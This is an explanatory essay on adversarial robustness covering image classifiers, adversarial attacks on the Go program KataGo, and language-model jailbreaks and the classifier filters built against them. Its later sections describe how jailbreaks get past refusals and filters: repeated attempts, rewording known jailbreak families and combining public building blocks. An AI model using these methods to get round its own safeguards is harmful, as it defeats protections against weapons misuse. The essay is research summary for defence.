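Computers store brightness in whole steps, so the number of adversarial pictures is finite, but it is far too large to list. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small test images, consists of 3,072 numbers. If an adversarial picture still fools the classifier when each number goes up one step, goes down one step or stays the same, in any combination, it has 3^3072 working versions, or about 10^1,466. A blocklist that compares pictures exactly would need an entry for each version.

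A filter that also blocks near-copies needs fewer entries, but still far too many. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that an adversarial region extends in about 25 independent directions. Suppose, as a rough model, that the region contains a 25-dimensional ball, and that each filter entry blocks a smaller ball with a tenth of the radius. Each entry then covers at most 1/10^25 of the larger ball, so the filter needs at least 10^25 entries to block the errors around a single photograph.

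Learned filters can catch more adversarial pictures, because they look for signs of tampering instead of particular pictures. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and got past all ten, in most cases by searching for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

### How a tiny error rate leaves an error near every point

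A classifier can be right about almost every picture and still have an error close to each one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) with an artificial task simple enough to analyse. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to classify each point by its sphere. The trained network made no mistakes on millions of random points, but a deliberate search still found misclassified points close to typical points on the same sphere.

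They proved that something like this has to happen whenever the network makes any errors at all on a noticeable share of the sphere. Suppose the network is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere. Of all the shapes those errors could form, a round cap keeps them farthest, on average, from everything else. In d dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d. A cap that covers a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at this height above the equator:

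height of the cap's edge ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. When d is large, nearly all points lie close to the equator, so this height is also roughly the distance from a typical point to the nearest error.

For μ of one in a million, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about 4.75 in magnitude, and dividing by √500 gives a distance of 0.21 to the nearest error. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so the nearest error is much closer than a typical point. On a three-dimensional globe, by contrast, a patch covering a millionth of the surface is typically a quarter of the way round from a random point.

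Improving the network makes an attacker's task surprisingly little harder. If the error rate falls to one in a billion, the missing mass, in blocklist terms, is almost zero, and a random tester will need a thousand times as many attempts to find an error. But the typical distance to the nearest error rises only from 0.21 to 0.27.

The theorem applies to points spread evenly over a sphere. Photographs are not distributed this way, and nobody has shown that errors on them must lie this close. The theorem also does not rule out a perfect solution. A program that measures each point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 classifies every point on both spheres correctly, and an attacker would have to move a point at least 0.15 to fool it.

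### Predictive but fragile features

Gilmer and colleagues explain how errors can be close to correctly classified pictures, but not why one altered picture fools several networks. To explain this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the category, though people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and so will any other network that learns from similar photographs.

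Their main experiment tested this directly. They altered each picture so that a network put it in a randomly chosen category, then relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with their correct labels. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had nothing to do with their labels, so the faint patterns must carry real information about the categories.

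Adversarial examples are hard to fix one by one because they are not isolated mistakes. The network has learned a real and useful pattern in photographs, and further training on photographs of the same kind does not penalize it for using that pattern.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training gives the network such a reason. The developers attack their own network during training and teach it the right answers to the attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues set this out as a min-max problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

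minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over all δ no larger than ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x a picture, y its correct category, δ the attacker's change to the picture and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. In the maximum inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the change within a budget ε that raises the loss most, and in the minimum outside, the defender chooses weights that keep even that loss low.

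Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it. They started from a random point within the budget, took a small step in the direction that increased the loss most, moved back inside the budget if the step had left it, and repeated this several times. They then updated the weights on the result and went on to the next picture.

The network can learn from this to resist changes that were not in its training, including changes to new photographs. In that respect it is a generator-level fix, unlike a list of known adversarial pictures. But it only partly works. When an attack could change each number by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, Madry and colleagues' network classified 46% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under their strongest attack.

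Researchers call this figure robust accuracy, and it has risen slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues reported about 75% later that year in *MeanSparse*. After seven years of work on small pictures with a fixed attack budget, an attacker could still defeat a record-holding network on about one picture in four. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. They found that people would level off at about the same point, because some attacks within the budget change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

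These percentages are upper bounds, since a better attack may find errors that the standard ones miss. The difference can be large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making the harmful direction hard to compute, which does not remove the harmful pictures. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. *Position* (2025), a paper on why even certified defences don't yet make a model secure, describes the same cycle of defence and attack over a longer period. For example, developers used adversarial training to stop single-step attacks, and attackers responded with attacks that take several steps.

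Adversarial training also covers only the kind of change the developers chose. A network trained against small shifts in brightness may still fail if the attacker rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing breaks the cycle for one kind of change, because it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and gives the commonest answer. If that answer comes up with probability p, and p is more than one half, then no change shorter than R can alter it:

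R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers.

This holds because the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the original picture, and an attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud. For the defender, the worst classifier that puts a share p of the cloud on the correct side has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. This boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre, so the attacker has to move the cloud at least that far to put half of the copies on the wrong side.

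If σ = 0.5, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Within this limit, the attacker could change a single number from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 numbers, each number changes by only 0.003, which is less than one brightness step out of 255.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the guarantee in much the same way as the 3/n rule limits what a clean test record can show. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993. That gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example, and doubling the radius would take hundreds of trillions of copies.

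The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those no attacker has thought of, so the defender doesn't need to find or count the failures. It doesn't cover changes beyond the radius. Moving a picture one pixel to the left makes no difference to a person but changes nearly every number in it, and the total change can easily exceed 1.16. The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. The noise hides detail too, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5.

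### Beating KataGo

Building a robust system looks much easier in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the rules always determine who has won. The best programs also learn by playing millions of games against themselves, which ought to expose their weaknesses.

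In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo would respond to any position, but it had no access to KataGo's weights. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

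Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The rule ended this class of failures and barely affected KataGo's strength. The patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both searched ahead.

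Wang and colleagues then ran the same training method against the patched program and found a worse attack, which they call the cyclic attack. The new adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to its ring until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it plays much better than the best human professionals, but the cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games against it, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Even at ten million visits, KataGo lost 72% of the time. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

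Amateurs easily beat the adversary. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also works on several other leading Go programs.

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, recalls that people first found the weakness in about 2020 or 2021, and that tests showed other programs shared it. So the developer knew about this class of weakness at least a year before anyone trained an adversary to exploit it.

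### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They played each defended program against the original cyclic adversary, then trained new adversaries to beat that program. The table gives the share of games the adversaries won, with KataGo's search setting in brackets.

| Defence | Old adversaries | Freshly trained adversaries |
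|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions, December 2023 network | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) |
| Training on hand-built positions, May 2024 network | 0% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% (512 visits), 42% (65,536 visits) |
| A different kind of network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

KataGo's developer had begun the training on hand-built positions in December 2022. KataGo still learned by playing itself, but a small fraction of its games, at first 0.08%, now started from positions with cyclic groups. As online players found more kinds of cyclic position, the developer added those too. By May 2023 the program won 94.1% of games against the original adversary even without search, and the later networks never lost to it.

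But the protection did not extend far beyond the positions in the collection. When Tseng and colleagues continued training an earlier adversary against the December 2023 network, it learned a slightly different cyclic attack and won 65% of games. It won only 27% when KataGo searched more deeply, at 65,536 visits. The developer added examples of this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, another round of training had produced an adversary that used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

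Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a sequence that depends on taking one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position makes the recapture illegal, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. The adversary won 91% of games this way at 512 visits, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research, KataGo's developer suggested that because similar shapes are fairly common in real games and almost always harmless, the network has probably learned to ignore the repetition rule even in the rare case where it matters.

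For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo was soon winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits against its current adversary, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

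A separate adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The undefended KataGo had lost nearly every game at that setting, so the nine rounds did make it harder to beat there.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top professionals when it searched deeply. The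 original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version with further training won 78% at 65,536. So the convolutional design is unlikely to be the main cause of the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack better.

### A known class with no end of instances

Nearly all of these attacks are cyclic. The rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person who understands the basic idea can deal with all of them. Tseng and colleagues note that the defence is easy to explain to a beginner. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle those and some close variants, but it did not learn the basic idea.

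To illustrate how many variants there are, KataGo's developer lists questions about a cyclic position, such as whether the ring encloses a large protected space, a small one or none; whether the group inside it is dead, alive or unsettled; and whether the ring is racing to capture another group, securing space of its own, or both. Just the eight listed questions that have two or three possible answers allow up to 864 combinations, although some are impossible. This count leaves out the size of the ring and the number of empty points next to each group, and each combination covers a huge number of actual positions.

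Such positions are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with any of them. The developer expects any one adversary to find one or two weaknesses, more or less arbitrarily, and exploit them without looking for the rest. An adversary that is already winning gains nothing by searching further. The number of attacks found so far therefore depends mainly on how many adversaries researchers have trained, and is weak evidence of how many weaknesses remain.

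Whether KataGo's failures are running out depends on whether we count classes or variants. The only three classes are the pass trick, the cyclic attack and the gift attack, but almost every new adversary has brought a new variant. If we count the variant each adversary uses most as one draw, nearly every variant drawn appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw will be a new variant is close to 100%. Variants are the better unit for judging KataGo's training because each repair covers roughly one variant.

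The count by class is also weak evidence that few classes exist, because most of the new adversaries in the main experiments were descended from the original cyclic one and so were likely to find cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues started two others from an early adversary that did not yet use the cyclic attack. One still learned a cyclic attack, but the other discovered the gift attack. Two searches are too few to estimate how many classes exist, but the results are consistent with there being many that nobody has found.

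Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, and their figures for total training support that, since the ninth adversary needed only 26% as much computing power as the program it was attacking. Within the nine rounds, however, the comparison favours the defender, because finding each new attack took about 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist it. This doesn't help a defender much in practice, because a developer who wants to repair a weakness before anyone exploits it has to find it as well as fix it, while an attacker can stop after finding one.

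"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" finds some hope in how easy it is to train a program to resist a known attack. If researchers could find attacks much more easily, they might be able to train a program on enough of them that it learned to resist the rest. The program would have to generalise better from each example than KataGo has, since no collection could include every cyclic position. The paper also suggests training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover such strategies without outside help, or letting the defended program keep learning while an attacker probes it. Continued learning would remove one of the attacker's main advantages, unlimited practice against an opponent that never changes.

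### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

The most direct later attempt at a repair, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers in a network trained on a million human games. The network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. It lost 23.91% of the games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games.

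This large improvement suggests that the network's design matters more than the vision transformer's results implied. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and all three defences that Tseng and colleagues studied also looked good against the old one. The network also still lost a quarter of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat, which is a poor result.

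KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention cyclic groups. Greater overall strength is weak evidence that this vulnerability was fixed, because KataGo was already stronger than any professional when the cyclic adversary beat it.

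Results against human players in ordinary games are no more informative. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by playing good Go, without any cyclic trick.

A month later, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie described a very different way to win in a livestream. Ke said that people had used deliberately foolish programs to beat the best ones, and had then found that humans could do it too. The player makes chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. Ke claimed that this works even after giving the program nine stones, the usual handicap for a beginner facing an expert. Ke was sure that the trick would have beaten AlphaGo, which once beat Ke easily, and said that even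 the best of today's programs can more or less be beaten. The description fits the cyclic attack, although Ke did not call it that. If it is the same attack, and Ke is right about today's programs, at least some of them still had the weakness more than three years after Wang and colleagues published it.

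## Jailbreaks and filters trained on known ones

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. People who search for jailbreaks, whether they work for the developers or mean harm, keep finding them, much as each newly trained adversary found another way to beat KataGo.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that someone without expert training would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon, so one lucky answer is of limited use. Each harmful answer is a failure instance, and the harmful answers one method can produce form a failure class.

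### Asking again

The simplest attack is to repeat a request. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the model will refuse all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. When p = 1/3, there is practically no chance of 100 refusals in a row.

Yet when researchers averaged over many requests, the share still refused fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalysed data from an earlier study of repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests on several leading models. Each request followed the exponential rule, but p varied widely between requests. The easy requests soon succeed, so after many attempts nearly all the remaining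 refusals come from requests with a very small p.

Suppose p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, in which the share of requests with p below x is √x. The average request succeeds on one attempt in three, but a tenth of all requests have a p below 1/100, and a hundredth have a p below 1/10,000. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives:

share still refused after k attempts = Γ(1.5) · Γ(k + 1) / Γ(k + 1.5) ≈ 0.886 / √k

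Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The model still refuses 8.8% of requests after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000, and an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the remaining share. More generally, with a Beta(a, b) distribution, the share declines in proportion to k^(−a). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent depends only on the hardest requests. Under some technical conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). The missing mass can follow a power law for the same reason, since it is also a sum of terms that shrink exponentially at different rates.

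A refusal rate measured on single attempts therefore doesn't show how well a model resists a persistent attacker. In this example, the model refuses two thirds of first attempts, but an attacker who can try each request 100 times gets answers to 91% of them. After that, the share of requests still refused falls slowly, which protects only the hardest requests.

Unlike with the other models in the data, attackers succeeded on every request to Llama 3 8B within their budget, and the share still refused fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of very hard requests for that model. They also found that fitting the distribution of p and calculating the curve from it works better than extending the curve directly. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the error of the estimate about tenfold.

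Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether the decline follows an exact power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) summarises two rival accounts. Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution, which gives an exact power law, while Halder and colleagues report that the power law gives way to an exponential decline after enough attempts. Biroli replies that this change is consistent with the limited number of requests in the test, since the hardest request on any finite list eventually dominates. In Biroli's model, the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate because p follows a roughly log-normal distribution, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does.

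The choice of curve affects extrapolation. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's fitted values imply that about 37% of requests are still refused after 100 attempts, with an exponent of about 0.5 at that point. A fixed power law with that exponent would leave 3.7% after 10,000 attempts, while Biroli's formula leaves about 0.4%. A defender who used the fixed law would overestimate the remaining refusals about ninefold. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear which curve fits large commercial models better.

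### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The same arithmetic applies to developers' tests, since a model answers far more requests in use than in any test. By the 3/n rule, a test without failures can't rule out rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model will respond to that request with the harmful behaviour. Two requests that the model refused may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion.

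A tester can estimate this probability by making the same request many times. For one exact wording of the answer, a single run is enough, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word and the tester can multiply them.

Jones and colleagues then study how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions and large n:

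−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−c)

The constants C and c depend on the model and the behaviour. Taking logarithms again turns this curve into a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of that probability shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. By the formula, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The most dangerous request should therefore succeed about 0.2% of the time among 10,000 requests, and about 1.7% of the time among 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no failures, but its elicitation probabilities can still be used to forecast this risk in a deployment 100 times larger.

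Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error across all settings to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole sample. This is a substantial advantage because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

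Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that used complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The worst request is also only part of the risk. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from samples of 1,000, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

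The forecasts assume that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in deployment. Attackers who change their requests in response to refusals break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues restrict their claims to attackers who don't adapt. A line through ten points is also sensitive to which requests were sampled. The researchers checked the forecasts for increases of at most three orders of magnitude in the number of requests, whereas a popular model may receive billions. They expect the line to extend that far, but they have no data to confirm it.

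### Turning one example into a thousand

Blocking the exact text of a jailbreak achieves very little, because an attacker can reword it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) try to block the whole family of similar jailbreaks instead. They give a language model one successful example from a family and ask it to write up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks for many other harmful requests. They then train a filter on these variants and on harmless requests, and use it to screen each message before it reaches the main model.

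They tested this with six known families of jailbreak and three models. With a single example from each family, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks from the same families more than 240-fold. For altered versions that were not in its training data, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the filter was trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

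Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a filter to match, which is close to an ordinary blocklist. Written from one example of each jailbreak family, the patterns cut attack success more than 15-fold on the families as first observed. On altered versions, they lost much more of their effect than the retrained filter did.

The altered versions all came from the same six families, so the 15-fold figure doesn't show what happens when an attacker invents a seventh. Suppose a tenth of attacks come from unobserved families, and the filter has no effect on them. Even if it cuts the rest 240-fold, the total falls less than tenfold. The relevant missing mass is therefore that of families, which Peng and colleagues did not try to estimate. They do warn that attackers who learn how the filter works may design attacks around it.

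The developer must also notice a jailbreak before responding to it. Peng and colleagues conclude that the approach suits harms that require a long series of exchanges, because the developer then has time to react. It is inadequate where one answer could do great damage.

### Filters trained on written rules

Sharma and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, start from the content a model should withhold instead of the jailbreaks people have found. They write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that describes permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry but restrict help with purifying certain chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Further steps translate and paraphrase these texts, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.

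The developers train two filters on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for somebody to exploit it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When graders required full detail, no single report contained answers to more than five.

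This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to use. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the test. Compared with the model alone, the next version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. But the people in the two-month test had not attacked this version, and its rules covered only chemical weapons.

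The test also showed how much the count of failures depends on how answers are judged. Graders compared each answer with a list of points that an unguarded model would cover, and Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited this scoring. Some used harmless-sounding versions of the questions, and others drew out very long answers that earned points through volume. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let part of an answer through after the filter had flagged it.

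In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an article on the results, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. In the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

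The public test was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the test, although in real use it could update them as attacks appeared. The test was harder in that participants had only seven days.

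### Later versions

The first filters read requests and answers separately, and testers found ways to exploit that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced them with one filter that reads the answer together with the request. This took more computation, so a smaller filter was put in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the better one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses what the model has already computed.

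People attacked all four systems. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attack methods that got a system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost of the filters | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
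| One combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computing power are impressive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run the model. A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, is also low enough for everyday use.

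The last row is only weak evidence that the final version is the most secure. If that version were as vulnerable as the two-stage system without a probe, testers would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the original separate filters, the chance would have been 12%. The three newer systems together provide better evidence of progress, since testers found eight vulnerabilities in about a million attempts. However, the systems guarded different models, and the later tests used different questions and prizes.

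Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. The 3/n rule, which works for hours as well as trials, gives an upper bound on the rate of about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. The public challenge had produced one in 3,700 hours, so this result is compatible with a system no stronger than the one people broke in 2025.

Differences in testers' skill make these figures even harder to interpret. No participant in the official test of the two-stage system found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The discovery rate for one group of testers was a poor predictor of what a more capable group could do. The company deserves credit for including this in the paper, since the headline result would look better without it.

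Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. They don't rely on this protection, because the large difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### A blocklist or something broader

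These filters are still blocklists in one respect, because any attack they fail to recognise succeeds. The constitution also describes permitted content, but mainly to reduce false alarms, and a request can get through without matching a permitted category.

These filters nevertheless cover much more than a list of known jailbreaks. There may be no end to the ways of asking for instructions, but an answer is useful to the attacker only if it contains certain information. A filter that recognises this information can block answers to requests nobody has seen before. The 95% result supports this, because the test included kinds of attack that Sharma and colleagues had left out of the training data. Similarly, adversarial training helps an image classifier resist changes that were not in its training data.

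The filter is vulnerable because information can take many forms, and an attacker needs only one that the filter misses and the model can still write. Such forms are harder to find when the filter reads the request alongside the answer, but that doesn't show how many are left.

The filters also don't fix the model they guard. It still holds the information and would give it to an attacker if the attacker got past the filter or somebody switched it off. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training the model to resist the attacks, or building the filter's signals into how the model chooses words, but they leave both to future work.

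Peng and colleagues note that many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them, some within hours of release, so filters that hold out for thousands of hours are a real advance. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Four models in July 2026

Anthropic tested its own filters, so an outside comparison is valuable. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They collected 67 building blocks from public jailbreaks and combined them automatically, with more than 100 million combinations possible. They tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical weapons,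 biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be explained by luck or scoring. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against people's judgements of 600 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three slightly older models. The graders missed about 24% of real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of safe answers as jailbreaks, so the true totals for the two weaker models may be higher.

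The expert's combinations succeeded 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and about 26 times as often against Gemini. The expert and random search did best in the same fields, so the expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Random search therefore located the weak points fairly well, but it greatly understated how easily a skilled attacker could exploit them.

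The $58 and $278 are plain averages, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues point out that this treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries, so they also calculate a cost that corrects for near-duplicates. They measure the overlap R between two jailbreaks as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number in either, leaving out blocks common to all the candidates. They then give each jailbreak u a weight w_u for how likely it is to pass their tests, and calculate:

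effective number = (sum of w_u)² / (sum of w_u · w_v · R_uv over all pairs u, v)

Each jailbreak also pairs with itself, with an overlap of 1. Ten equally good jailbreaks with nothing in common have an effective number of ten. If every two of them share half their building blocks, the effective number is 100/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8, and the estimated cost rises by a factor of 5.5.

With this correction, and with a stricter check that each jailbreak works reliably, the cost for a single field ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where no combination was universal for any of the four models. For fields without a success, Timm and colleagues use the 3/n rule to derive a lower bound of about $14,200.

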